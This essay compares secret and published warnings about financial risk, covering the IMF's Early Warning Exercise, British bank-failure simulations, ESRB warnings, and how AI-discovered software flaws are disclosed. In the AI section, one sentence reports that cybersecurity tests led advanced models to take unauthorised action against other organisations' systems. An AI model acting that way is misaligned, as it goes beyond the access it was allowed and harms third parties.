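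Even if a fall in share prices could be traced to a public warning, it would not necessarily count as harm. If investors read about the circular deals and decide to pay 3% less for AI shares, the warning has partly worked, because a small fall now may prevent a larger one later. To show that publication caused damage, someone would have to find a sound company or bank that lost its funding because of the warning. There is good evidence that something close to this happened in 1932, when depositors withdrew money from banks named in lists in the newspaper, but none so far that the general warnings of 2026 had this effect.

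## Do private warnings change what governments do?

Robinson asked officials in member countries whether the exercise had changed any of their policies or led to further work in their finance ministry or central bank. Very few could name a case. He gives two small examples. A central bank governor asked staff to study what a risk raised in the session would mean for their country, and a finance minister put an idea from the session into a speech.

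Robinson does not report that the study led to a new policy or that the speech prepared voters for one. The exercise had run about ten times by then, and ministers were keen to attend, so this is a meagre result.

It is also weak evidence because many of the officials had never heard what the warnings were, so they could not have traced a policy back to them. IMF staff were more positive and told Robinson that some policymakers' views on particular risks had changed noticeably after a session. They may be right, but staff have reason to think well of warnings they wrote, and ministers may have changed their views because of other things they read between meetings.

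For its 2019 evaluation, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office surveyed the offices that represent member countries on the Executive Board. More than 90% of those that expressed a view said their authorities found the IMF's presentation useful. But more than 90% also found the published *Global Financial Stability Report* useful for understanding global risks, so the private presentation did not stand out.

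There is more evidence of influence for the public report than for the private session. Several European Union officials told the evaluators that the report's views on euro area banks had made an impact, partly because the IMF's leaders repeated them. The evaluators also called its work on China's shadow banks, asset managers and market liquidity particularly influential. Far more people read the report than attend the session, so more people can vouch for it, and "influential" may mean only that officials talked about it. Still, officials could remember public warnings that had mattered to them but struggled to remember private ones that had.

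### Between the minister and the ministry

Even a minister who believes a warning needs other people to act on it. In the hypothetical example of Country A, the remedy was for banks in Country B to raise another $12 billion of capital. Country B's finance minister would have to persuade the bank supervisor, whose staff would have to work out which banks lacked capital and draft a requirement. Few of them would have been at the meeting, and ministers and the holders of shared seats often passed on little of what they had heard.

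According to Robinson, IMF staff tended to treat each round of the exercise as a one-off event, meant to influence thinking rather than to reach agreement. They hoped it would indirectly affect policy but made little attempt to find out whether it did.

Robinson thought poor communication had probably weakened the April 2013 warning about the end of easy money in the United States. IMF management itself commissioned a study of the subject across departments only after markets took fright in May, and staff finished it in September. *IMF Surveillance Following the Crisis*, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's main report on those years, found that officials had trouble absorbing the messages from the IMF's various risk exercises. They also said its warnings about the euro crisis and the US policy change had been neither timely nor clear.

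Secret warnings can still lead to follow-up. The IMF also keeps its Vulnerability Exercise internal, but from early 2013 staff used the results to decide which countries to watch most closely and where technical assistance was most urgent. Those results go to the IMF's own management, who can assign follow-up work, whereas the Early Warning Exercise's warnings go to a committee of ministers who have no power over one another and leave without an agreed conclusion.

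Four years after Robinson, Zettelmeyer found that policymakers who missed the session still rarely learned what had happened in it. He concluded that the exercise could work only by changing the minds of the few top policymakers who attended. The 2019 evaluation also found that most senior officials did not know what their own ministers had heard.

The IMF describes more follow-up, writing in its 2023 factsheet that it uses its monitoring of countries, regions and the world economy "to follow up on EWE findings and policy recommendations". Senior staff had told the 2019 evaluators that the exercise helped shape the IMF's work agenda.

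Both accounts could be true. An IMF team might raise a danger during a country's annual consultation without telling officials that it came from the exercise. But Robinson asked what governments did, and the IMF factsheet describes what the fund's own staff do. It doesn't name any government that changed its policies.

### Britain rehearses a bank failure

The British authorities gave themselves a private warning three years before the run on Northern Rock. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then the financial regulator, shared responsibility for dealing with a banking crisis. From 2004 they held simulations of emergencies together, including a cyberattack on the financial system, a flu pandemic and several kinds of financial crisis. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, describes the lessons of these exercises in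 *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009).

One of the first simulations, in 2004, was about a large financial institution that had run short of cash. Officials noted in their report that nobody had thought much about how to handle a large firm that was insolvent rather than just short of cash, or who would be in charge. In 2005 the three authorities concluded that the law was not good enough for a crisis. It left them to choose between letting a failing bank collapse and bailing it out.

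The Treasury did not consider the work a priority, because the economy was doing well and other crisis planning seemed more pressing. After further simulations in December 2006 and March 2007, the authorities decided to develop a special insolvency procedure for banks, and in May they agreed to write a consultation document. Savers were queuing outside Northern Rock in September, and the authorities published a discussion paper in October.

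Because of this gap in the law, Northern Rock's depositors would have been treated like any other creditors under ordinary insolvency rules and lost access to their savings for months. The Treasury and its advisers thought taxpayers might lose between £2 billion and £10 billion. A better law would not have solved every problem, because the bank closed accounts by hand. It expected to take up to 12 weeks to repay its depositors and to make mistakes in a quarter of cases. The government's guarantees eventually covered up to £51 billion of the bank's liabilities.

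Edward Leigh, who chaired the House of Commons committee that examines public spending, said in the UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) that the Treasury's lack of preparation was evident in 2004 "but nothing much was done". This is a little harsh, since officials kept working on the problem, but after three years they had only agreed to write a document.

The real run on Northern Rock had a much quicker effect. By February 2008 Parliament had passed a law that let the Treasury take over a failing bank. That September the regulator declared another mortgage lender, Bradford & Bingley, in default on a Saturday, and by Monday the Spanish bank Santander's British subsidiary had bought its deposits and branches. The auditors credited the experience of Northern Rock for this response. The simulations may have helped too, since officials already knew which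 powers they lacked.

This case is difficult for defenders of private warnings. The people who found the weakness worked for the British institutions that could fix it, so they had no foreign government to persuade. They wrote the problem down rather than relying on a minister to remember a presentation, and they encountered it again in further simulations. They still put off fixing it, much as Ghosh and colleagues would have expected during a boom.

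Publishing the 2005 conclusion might have helped, at little risk. It was about the law and did not identify a weak bank, so the Treasury could probably have published a consultation paper in calm conditions instead of in the middle of a banking crisis, as it eventually did. However, voters in 2005 might not have cared about insolvency law for banks.

Leigh's committee asked officials to act swiftly on any shortcomings in future simulations. In 2015 another Commons committee was still dissatisfied. The UK Parliament's *Treasury has not learned a key lesson of 2007 crash* called for the Treasury to hold "war games" with the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the old regulator's successors. The Treasury replied that the MPs had "entirely missed the point" and that it had learned the lessons of the crisis, according to The Herald's *Key financial lessons not learned*.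 To judge who was right, the public would have needed to know what the authorities had rehearsed and what they had fixed afterwards.

### Proposals for a more useful exercise

Momani, Brooks and colleagues argued in *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise* (2013) that the IMF and the FSB had not fully benefited from working together. The same five researchers had proposed detailed remedies in a policy brief that April, starting with the exercise's purpose. Some of the people they interviewed thought it should warn only about tail risks, some wanted it to include more immediate dangers, and others mainly valued it as a structured conversation. The researchers thought ministers were less likely to act on a warning if they did not know whether it concerned a tail risk or a more immediate danger.

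They also wanted the FSB to open an office in Washington, as the World Health Organization had done, so that its staff could work with the IMF's daily. The FSB would also need more staff. They thought the IMF should consult regularly, and more widely outside rich countries, because its conversations with investors and academics seemed improvised. When the two institutions disagreed, they should say so clearly. National officials said such differences had helped them see which problems were hardest.

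They proposed a short publication partly to give the exercise more influence. The *Global Financial Stability Report* and the *World Economic Outlook* reach the middle and senior officials who prepare policy, but the exercise does not. Robinson supported the proposal and also wanted a small permanent unit, under a very senior official, to run the exercise and coordinate all the IMF's work on global risks. Someone would then still be responsible for a warning after the ministers' meeting ended.

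Zettelmeyer proposed an extra confidential meeting, a repeat presentation for deputies and senior IMF staff, and a single team from the IMF and FSB. The extra meeting could be attached to the one that ministers' deputies hold two or three weeks before the main session, which would give officials time to brief their ministers. The joint team would brainstorm together and might give one presentation, with the two speakers taking turns. He doubted that the FSB could agree to a joint team, because its members would need to be as independent of national officials as the IMF's team is.

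The repeat presentation looks the most practical because it needs no change in the FSB's rules and the slides already exist. It would also give the warning directly to the people who would have to do the work. The main drawback is that each additional listener makes a leak more likely.

According to the 2019 evaluation, a group of eminent persons appointed by the G20 recommended in 2018 that the exercise help ministers discuss "concrete actions" against the dangers they heard about. Some officials disagreed and told the evaluators that the exercise was only ever meant to provide an informed exchange of views. If they are right, it is unfair to criticize the exercise for changing so few policies, though its first official aim was to allow governments to correct weaknesses in time.

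### What became of the proposals

The IMF has publicly adopted little of this. In 2018 the two presentations were still separate, and people outside the meeting still rarely heard the message. In its 2023 factsheet, the IMF wrote that it and the FSB cooperate closely "to provide an integrated perspective", but it described much the same division of labour as before. The findings still went to senior officials at the spring and autumn meetings, and the IMF did not mention a published summary, a repeat session for deputies or a briefing for the Executive Board afterwards. The October 2025 agenda still included a restricted session for ministers.

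Some changes went in the direction the evaluators wanted. Robinson had asked the IMF to publish regular descriptions of its models, and in 2021 it published a paper on the new ones. The IMF's presentation in October 2018 returned to financial risks after two years of focusing on politics and technology, a focus that had concerned Zettelmeyer. But his paper came out only that December, so the return may have been a coincidence.

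The IMF could also have made changes without announcing them, such as adding a private briefing for deputies, which would leave no more public trace than the session itself. The evidence from 2014 to 2019 supports the criticism well, but it is getting old.

### Thirty warnings and no disaster

If officials cannot say whether the warnings changed anything, researchers might still try to judge whether the warnings were good, though this would be hard even if the IMF published all of them.

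Suppose the Exercise had given one warning in each round for fifteen years, or thirty in all, and each was about a different, clearly defined disaster with a 5% chance of happening. If the disasters were independent, the chance that none of them happened would be 0.95^30, or about 21%. A team that judged every danger perfectly would therefore have about a one in five chance of seeing none of its warnings come true in fifteen years.

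An outsider has to guess the true probabilities from the results. The table compares the accurate team with an alarmist one, whose "5%" dangers really had a 1% chance of happening, and a complacent one, whose "5%" dangers had a 10% chance.

| Disasters that followed the thirty warnings | Alarmist team (true chance 1%) | Accurate team (true chance 5%) | Complacent team (true chance 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
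| None | 74% | 21% | 4% |
| One | 22% | 34% | 14% |
| Two | 3% | 26% | 23% |
| Three or more | Under 1% | 19% | 59% |

If none of the disasters happens, the team was probably alarmist, but an accurate team would still have a 21% chance of that record. If one happens, the record barely helps distinguish an accurate team from an alarmist one. The IMF would need to give 59 warnings, which would take almost thirty years, to bring an accurate team's chance of seeing no disasters below 5%.

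In practice the problem is harder, because warnings are not independent. The IMF's public reports, for example, repeatedly warned about Chinese corporate debt. Suppose the thirty warnings covered only six dangers, each repeated five times, and each danger had the same 5% chance of happening. An accurate team would then have a 74% chance of none of its warnings coming true, the same figure the table gives for the alarmist team.

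Effective warnings can also make the team look as if it raised false alarms, because they make the predicted disasters less likely. If ministers acted on all thirty original warnings and halved the probability of each disaster, the chance that none would happen would rise from 21% to 47%.

An evaluator who looked only at the warnings issued would miss mistaken silences. Zettelmeyer gives the example of a team that warns of a disaster only when it thinks the chance is at least 2%. It puts one danger at 1% and says nothing, but the true chance is 20%, and the disaster happens. The chance of a repeat is now 5%, so the team issues a warning, and everyone accuses it of being wise after the event. The late warning is correct, and the mistake was the earlier silence.

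A warning is less useful when it is one of many. In February 2013, the IMF's Tail Risk Group included the danger from a change in US monetary policy, but as one of 19 possible tail risks. Anyone who lists 19 independent dangers, each with a 5% chance of happening, has a 62% chance of being right about at least one. A minister cannot prepare for all 19, so an evaluator should give a warning much less credit if it was one item on a long list than if it took up half the presentation.

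### Checking the warnings without publishing them

An evaluator with access can avoid some of these problems. The National Audit Office could tell the public in 2009 what officials had learned from their 2004 simulations, because the officials had written a report and the auditors had the authority to examine the Treasury's work. Zettelmeyer was able to judge the quality of the IMF's presentations in a similar way, but he disclosed only five good examples. The next evaluator could keep the subjects secret and still publish how many dangers the IMF had warned about, how many of the shocks occurred, and how often the damage was as bad as the IMF had told ministers it would be.

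An evaluator could use that last figure to apply Zettelmeyer's test for exaggeration to the private warnings. The evaluator can also check whether the weakness was real by using data that became available after the IMF gave the warning. Neither test requires waiting for a crisis.

Both depend on what the IMF wrote down at the time. For each warning, staff could record the event they had in mind, the period it covered, its rough probability, the expected damage and the recommended remedy. They should also list the dangers they considered but left out. If the IMF gave a sealed copy to its evaluation office on the day of the session, nobody could improve the record later. Staff would probably dislike putting numbers on political risks, and the numbers would often be little better than guesses, but without them nobody could show that a warning that something "could" happen was wrong.

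Releasing these records after a delay would let outsiders check the evaluator's judgement. They could see whether the reasoning was sound and whether the IMF had been telling the public something different. A few years would be too short a time to establish whether warnings about unlikely events were accurate.

To find out whether warnings change policy, the IMF would need a record of what governments promised to do. Taking minutes of the ministers' conversation would probably discourage questions, as it did at the Fed. The IMF could instead write to each constituency a month later and ask what its members planned to do, and by when. Members could answer that they planned to do nothing if they gave a reason, since Robinson thought that only some warnings called for action. This would resemble the "act or explain" duty in European law, but it would be confidential and voluntary.

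Country B might write in its entry that its banks would raise $12 billion within a year. If they did, their capital ratio would rise from 10% to 12%, and the evaluator could confirm the increase from the supervisor's figures whether or not Country A ever had a crisis. The British authorities would have written in their entry for 2005 that the law on failing banks needed changing, and that change would have been overdue by 2006.

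Country B may have been planning to strengthen its banks anyway, so a kept promise does not prove that the warning had an effect. Shared seats allow a fairer test than comparing countries that attended with those that did not, since the countries with their own seats are mostly large and rich. The Netherlands, for example, took over the Dutch-Belgian seat from Belgium between the autumn 2025 and spring 2026 meetings. If a country acts on the IMF's concerns more often in the years when its minister holds the seat, the session is probably having some effect. The comparison would fail if the other country's minister used the group's second place in the room, so the evaluator would need the attendance list.

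## How the European Systemic Risk Board chooses between secret and public warnings

The "act or explain" duty comes from the law that created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the European Union's financial system as a whole. The ESRB started work in Frankfurt in January 2011 and, like the Early Warning Exercise, was a response to the 2007–08 financial crisis. It can warn a government in secret, as the IMF and the FSB do, but its members can also vote to publish a warning. They have published every warning known to outsiders.

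A General Board with 37 voting members decides whether a warning is secret or public, according to the ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024). Each of the 27 EU countries has one vote, which its central bank governor usually casts. The other ten votes belong to the European Central Bank (ECB), the European Commission, the EU's three financial supervisory agencies and the leaders of two advisory committees. The ECB's president, currently Christine Lagarde, chairs the General Board.

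### Who votes, who hears and who must answer

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), last amended in 2025, sets the rules. When the ESRB finds a significant risk, it must issue a warning. It can address the warning to the whole EU, a member country, a national supervisor, the ECB as a bank supervisor, an EU agency or the authorities that wind up failing banks, but not to individual banks.

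Besides warnings, the ESRB can issue recommendations, which include a remedy and a deadline. In the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2014), telling a driver "You are driving too fast" is a warning and "slow down" is a recommendation, although the driver learns the same thing from both. The main practical difference is that only a recommendation obliges the recipient to answer. Lawmakers had expected the ESRB to warn first and to recommend only if necessary.

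The European Systemic Risk Board can issue a warning by simple majority, but it needs two-thirds of the votes to issue a recommendation or to publish either one. If all 37 members vote, 19 can issue a warning but 25 are needed to publish it. A warning with 22 supporters would therefore be issued in secret, and any 13 members can block publication.

Before publishing a warning, the ESRB must tell the Council, which represents the EU's governments, early enough for it to react. It must also tell the recipient, who has the right to publish a reply. According to the European Commission, lawmakers wanted some confidentiality because they shared Jean-Pierre Landau's fear that a published warning could be self-fulfilling. Some of those the Commission consulted thought the procedure might be excessive, and having to inform the Council had sometimes caused delays.

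When the ESRB sends a secret warning to an institution, it must also send it in confidence, at the same time, to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the supervisory agencies. Its chair also meets the leaders of the Parliament's economic committee in private at least twice a year. If the ESRB thinks an emergency may be coming, it sends the Council a confidential warning so that governments can decide whether to declare one.

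The hypothetical Country B, whose banks needed another $12 billion of capital, shows how "act or explain" works. The ESRB could recommend that Country B's bank supervisor require the capital within a year. The supervisor would have to report what it had done to the ESRB, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, or justify doing nothing. If the ESRB found the answer inadequate, it would in confidence tell the supervisor and the EU institutions. The ESRB could not fine anyone or force the banks to raise the money. But if the recommendation was public, the Parliament could invite the ESRB's chair to present the finding, and the supervisor could ask to take part in the discussion.

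### Eighteen countries and their housing markets

Before August 2014, the ESRB published seven recommendations but no warnings. Its first public warnings, in 2016, were about housing. The table uses dates from the ESRB's *Warnings* page and includes every public warning to date.

| Subject | Recipients | Adopted | Published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom | 22 September 2016 | 28 November 2016 | 67 |
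| Housing | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | 27 June 2019 | 23 September 2019 | 88 |
| Housing | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | 2 December 2021 | 11 February 2022 | 71 |
| Financial system | The EU and national supervisors | 22 September 2022 | 29 September 2022 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks using AI | EU institutions and member countries | 25 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 12 |

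On the day it adopted its 2016 warnings about particular countries, the ESRB also decided to publish them, according to its press release. They took more than two months to appear because the ESRB gave each government time to respond, then published the replies as well.

The dangers were similar in each round. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg real estate facing medium term vulnerabilities* lists high or rising household debt, doubts about whether families could repay it, fast growth in mortgages, looser lending standards and high house prices. SeeNews' *ESRB warns Croatia on medium term residential real estate vulnerabilities* reported that the ESRB was also concerned that Croatia's authorities had set no explicit limits on borrowing.

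Housing market weaknesses build up over years, and depositors do not usually withdraw their money because house prices look high, so the ESRB could name countries with little risk of causing a panic. The housing warnings are therefore weak evidence that it would be safe to name a country whose banks were about to run out of cash.

All 18 countries tightened their rules after the warnings, according to the ESRB's 2024 report. Most required banks to hold more capital or limited how much people could borrow to buy a home. The ESRB later judged that eight had done enough and ten had not. It sent recommendations to eight of those ten and planned to look again at the other two, Bulgaria and Croatia, in early 2025. In July 2026 Croatia's central bank was still warning about rapid growth in lending and house prices, according to Croatia Week's *Croatian Central Bank warns of rising interest rate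 and property market risks* (2026).

Publishing a warning evidently does not guarantee a quick response. Luxembourg was among the slow countries. Nearly three years after receiving its first warning, it still had not adopted a proposed law that would let the authorities limit mortgage borrowing, according to Delano. British officials had taken about as long, in private, to agree to write a document about failing banks.

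It is also unclear how much of the tightening was due to the warnings. The ESRB warned the countries with the most worrying housing markets, whose authorities already had good reasons to act. Peltonen (2025), in *Residential real estate sector vulnerabilities*, counted 24 EU members with at least one limit on mortgage borrowing. Only 14 current members had ever received a housing warning, so at least ten introduced limits without one. They may have acted to avoid a warning, as the ESRB's 2024 report suggests authorities sometimes do, or simply because they thought the limits were sensible.

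### How the ESRB grades compliance

The 2024 report also has figures for "act or explain". By then the ESRB had assessed 24 of its recommendations and graded every recipient. The recipient had complied in 61% of cases, largely complied in 16% and partly complied in 3%. In the remaining 20%, the recipient had not acted but had given an explanation that the ESRB accepted. Only one case was graded as outright non-compliance, and it concerned the risk that firms would run short of cash when they had to cover losses on derivatives.

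Four people connected with the ESRB, led by its first vice-chair, Olli Rehn, wrote the report and concluded that the system worked well. Another of the four, Stephen Cecchetti, had told the Istanbul seminar in 2009 that warnings were unlikely to be heeded. His apparent change of mind is mildly encouraging, but by 2024 he was a vice-chair of the ESRB's scientific committee and was helping to assess an institution he belonged to.

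The percentages probably make the system look more effective than it is. Each recipient's grade counts equally, and a recommendation may have from 1 to 90 recipients. If 90 authorities follow an easy recommendation about collecting data and ten governments ignore hard ones about mortgages, the compliance rate is 90%. The housing results are a stricter test because the ESRB assessed whether each country's policy was enough to contain the danger. It found that more than half of the policies were not.

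Even so, the ESRB can say who acted, who did not and what reasons they gave, whereas Robinson had to ask officials whether they remembered changing anything because of the Early Warning Exercise.

### The general warning of September 2022

In 2022 the ESRB issued its first warning about the whole financial system. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, inflation was higher than forecasters had expected, and borrowing was becoming more expensive. The ESRB had already expressed concern in press releases in March and June. In September its members decided that the risks had grown enough for a formal warning.

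*Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 22 September 2022* (2022) describes three severe risks. Companies and households might struggle to repay their debts. Asset prices might fall sharply and leave some investors short of cash. A weaker economy might also damage banks that were still dealing with bad loans from the pandemic. The ESRB warned that these could happen together and make each other worse.

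In its warning, the ESRB asked banks to plan for severe but plausible losses and asked authorities to keep or increase the extra capital that banks hold for bad times. It also wanted investment funds to check that they could pay investors who withdrew their money. These requests are a practical reason for publication, since a secret warning to supervisors would not have directly reached thousands of private firms. In official remarks that December, distributed by Publicnow (2022), a speaker said the warning reflected "the exceptional times in which we live".

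EUobserver's *EU officials were warned of risk over issuing financial warning* reported that officials were told beforehand that issuing a financial warning could itself be risky.

The ESRB published the warning on 29 September, a day after the Bank of England had stepped in to calm the market for British government bonds, as Naked Capitalism's *European Systemic Risk Board Issues First Ever “General Warning”* (2022) pointed out. British pension funds had used borrowed money and were having to sell bonds quickly to raise cash. The ESRB had adopted its warning about falling prices and cash shortages six days before the intervention, but investors could not read it until the trouble had started. Any attempt to measure the warning's effect on prices would also have to separate it from the effect of the much larger news from London.

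No financial crisis followed in the EU. A year later, Lagarde said the worst case might not have materialised but "channels of contagion could still re-emerge", PostTrade 360 reported. The ESRB said in its 2024 report that the warning had helped policymakers push through reforms, but that its effect was difficult to quantify. It did not name any reform that depended on the warning, and had acknowledged in the warning itself that some countries had already tightened their rules. At best, this record shows that publication did no visible harm and may have done some good.

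### The warning about AI in 2026

The ESRB published no warnings between April 2025 and March 2026, according to the list in its annual report (ESRB, 2026), but it issued a recommendation in September 2025 about stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value. It was worried about coins that companies inside and outside the EU issue jointly, and it asked the Commission either to treat them as prohibited under current law or to develop safeguards.

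Its next warning, in June 2026, was about cyberattacks using the most capable AI models. *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) explains that these models can turn a software flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, which used to take experts days or weeks. Banks might then have to choose between leaving a flaw open and installing a fix they had not properly tested. The ESRB expected AI to help defenders eventually but thought attackers would have the advantage in the short to medium term. It also admitted that there was "no fully effective mitigation framework available".

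On the day the warning came out, the ECB sent a letter asking the chief executives of large euro area banks to assess the threat and prepare an action plan by 31 October. Recipients of a warning have no duty to reply, but the ECB supervises these banks and can check whether they did what it asked. In *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the ESRB promised to review the danger every quarter.

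### The warnings nobody can count

The public does not know whether the ESRB has ever issued a secret warning. In its 2014 review, the European Commission refused to discuss confidential warnings, "if any". It also wrote that the ESRB had issued "solely recommendations", which suggests there had been no secret warnings by then. The ESRB's own 2024 report gives a total of four warnings, counting each round of housing warnings as one, and all four are public. Read literally, this means there had been no secret ones. But a published report might leave them out, and the ESRB's annual report has to include only what the ESRB has decided to make public.

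Secrecy also conflicts with the ESRB's duty to use colours to show how serious each risk is. It now publishes an assessment that marks severe risks in red, elevated ones in orange and the rest in yellow. The Commission noticed in 2014 that if a secret warning raises the level of a risk, the ESRB must either change the published colour and reveal the warning, or leave the colour unchanged and mislead the public. The ESRB would have faced this choice in June 2026, when it raised cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe", if it had kept the AI warning secret.

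### What the choice costs

The ESRB believes publication puts useful pressure on governments, and writes on its warnings page that "disclosure can help foster compliance". Publication also lets outsiders check the ESRB's work, which they cannot do with the IMF's private warnings. Anyone can compare the 2016 housing warnings with what happened to prices, or read a government's objections and decide who was right.

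People who expect to publish a text may write it more cautiously. In the 2022 warning, the ESRB noted that some countries depended more than others on Russian energy but named none of them. It also reassured readers that the banking sector as a whole was well capitalised. Ministers might have learned more from a private list of the most exposed countries. But in the AI warning the ESRB was blunt about the lack of a full remedy, and in the housing warnings it named 18 governments. Without a private version of any of these texts, readers cannot know what the writers took out.

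Countries may also resist being named. The rules let them complain through the Council, and 13 of the 27 national votes are enough to stop publication. The eight countries in the 2016 round were too few to do this alone. The housing warnings went to ministers, and the voting members have some distance from them because they cannot hold a post in a national government or take instructions from one. But a central bank governor may still not want to embarrass the finance minister at home. The General Board's meetings are confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether this has ever changed a vote.

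| | Early Warning Exercise | ESRB |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Ministers and governors in the room; fewer than a third of IMF members have direct access | The responsible authority, the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the EU's supervisory agencies |
| Record | The IMF keeps its presentation, but nobody takes official minutes of the replies | A formal written warning; written answers to recommendations |
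| Follow-up | Governments have no duty to respond | The ESRB monitors what happens, and recipients of recommendations must act or explain |
| Release | The presentations stay secret, though some themes appear later in IMF reports | A two-thirds vote in each case, with no release date for anything kept secret |

The ESRB's design is better on the first three points. Like the exercise, it keeps the members' discussion private, but the warning itself can be published. A fixed release date would answer Joseph Stiglitz's worry about endless secrecy, but the ESRB has none. Lawmakers could require the ESRB to publish every warning after, say, five years, unless two-thirds of the members voted to wait longer.

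The IMF could not simply copy the ESRB's vote. Its committee of ministers works by consensus, so one angry government might be able to block publication, and many of the voters would represent the countries named in the warning. The IMF's management would probably have to decide instead. The right of reply would be easier to adopt. A government that disagreed with the IMF could publish its reasons alongside the warning, as the countries that received housing warnings did, and would have less excuse for demanding changes to the text.

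## How AI findings differ from financial warnings

The European Systemic Risk Board could safely publish its June 2026 warning about AI and cyberattacks because the warning did not describe any particular flaw. Companies whose models find the flaws have a harder choice about whether to publish, because their findings are closer to instructions than to a forecast. Someone could use a published finding the same day to break into a bank or a hospital.

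### Four reasons for holding a finding back

A company or government may keep a finding secret because it is an information hazard, meaning true information that would help someone do harm if it spread. A description of an unrepaired software flaw is one example. It takes only one hostile reader to exploit such a flaw, so it may already be dangerous when five outsiders know about it, whereas a rumour that reached only five of the 100 depositors in the invented bank run would have done no damage. If 50 organisations share such a secret and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

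Officials may keep a financial warning private because they fear it would cause a panic. The damage in a panic comes from how ordinary people react, so a false report can do as much harm as a true one, whereas a false description of a software flaw doesn't help anyone break in. A deposit guarantee can calm savers, but reassurance doesn't work on attackers, because they aren't acting out of fear.

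Publishing some findings would reveal a company's secrets. Bank supervisors see loan books and customers' names that competitors would want, and AI companies have training methods and unreleased models to protect. This kind of secrecy serves the business more than the public, and a company can easily present it as concern for safety. Martin reported that cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had led advanced models to take unauthorised action against other organisations' systems. Disclosing that this happened may embarrass the company but gives an attacker very little help, while explaining how a model got in could help an attacker a good deal.

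Finally, a government may want to keep a weakness secret from its rivals, either for national security or to exploit it. This seldom arises in finance, because a banking crisis in one large country tends to hurt the others too, as in the chain of losses from Country A to Country C. But a government can repair a software flaw in its own systems and still use it against another country's.

| Reason for secrecy | In finance | In AI | What ends the need for it |
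|---|---|---|---|
| The content helps an attacker | Rare, except for flaws in banks' computer systems | The main reason for hiding software flaws and weaknesses in encryption | A repair that users have installed |
| Release causes panic | The main reason for not naming weak banks | Possible if people lose trust in a system they all use | A remedy that people believe in |
| It reveals company secrets | Loan books and customers' names | Training methods and unreleased models | Time, as the information goes out of date |
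| It touches national security | Unusual | Common when governments or armies use the same systems | A government's decision, with no natural date |

### Telling the repairers first

Security researchers have a standard practice for avoiding helping attackers, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who maintain the software, who confirm it, then write and test a repair (a patch). The two sides agree on a date for the maintainers to release the patch and tell the public why it matters. If the maintainers do nothing, the finder may publish anyway after a deadline, often 90 days.

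The secrecy normally ends when the patch comes out, because users need to know to install it. The patch also reveals the flaw, since anyone can compare the new code with the old. In July 2026 the developers of WordPress, software for running websites, released patches for a critical flaw. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) records the first suspicious probing at 23:29 UTC on the day of the release. After that, keeping quiet about the flaw would have left more website owners than attackers unaware of it.

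A deadline deals with Joseph Stiglitz's worry that the time for public discussion never comes. Under a 90-day rule, the public would have heard about the gap in Britain's law on failing banks by early 2006, well before the run on Northern Rock. The rule would be much more dangerous for a bank short of capital, because publishing the shortfall after a missed deadline could ruin the bank. Users of unrepaired software also suffer if the finder publishes the flaw, but they can at least switch the software off.

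The closest equivalent to coordinated disclosure in finance is probably the 2009 US bank stress test, in which the government published each bank's capital shortfall only after promising to fill it.

### Mythos and the briefing Bailey asked for

Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in early April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* reports that, in Anthropic's internal tests, the model turned flaws into working attacks on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases.

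The IMF and World Bank spring meetings began a few days later. Most policymakers had expected to talk about the conflict in the Middle East, but Mythos dominated their discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, spoke at Columbia University of waking up to find that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole ...", which suggests that he learned about it from the news. Christine Lagarde said there was no framework "to actually mind those things", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Financial Officials Sound Alarm About Anthropic’s Banking Risk*.

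Anthropic limited the model to members of a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Estimates of the programme's membership range from about 40, in The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*, to 50. Members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and one large bank, JPMorgan Chase. The Next Web reported that the model had also reached Japan's largest banks by mid-May.

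Most bank supervisors did not have access to Mythos. Those outside the programme were asking to use the model or to have a regulator use it for them, and euro area finance ministers had made their own demands. British banks had received a briefing within days of Bailey's speech, and the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury had called in the heads of large American banks. A briefing is a poor substitute for access because a bank outside the programme could not use Mythos to search the old systems it had built itself. The bank would still benefit when Microsoft repaired software they both used.

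This order makes sense under coordinated disclosure, because software companies, unlike finance ministers, can repair flaws. But it also left supervisors dependent on Anthropic's account of what its model could do. Supervisors who doubt a bank's figures can inspect its books, but they had no comparable way to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos, and a company has commercial reasons to describe its product as powerful.

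On 18 May the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic, at Bailey's request, would brief the FSB's members on the flaws Mythos had found in the financial system's defences. Reuters' *Anthropic to brief global watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* quotes an FSB spokesperson who welcomed "engagement with Anthropic and other firms" but gave no date. According to The Next Web's article, Anthropic was still preparing the briefing and nobody had disclosed the timing, although the headline suggests that it was under way.

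The FSB's plenary met in London two weeks later. The Financial Stability Board's (2026) public account of the meeting said that powerful new AI models had concerned regulators and might sharply increase cyber risks, but did not mention a briefing from Anthropic. Bailey had asked for the briefing and Anthropic had reportedly agreed to give it, but these accounts do not establish whether it took place, either at the plenary or at a separate meeting.

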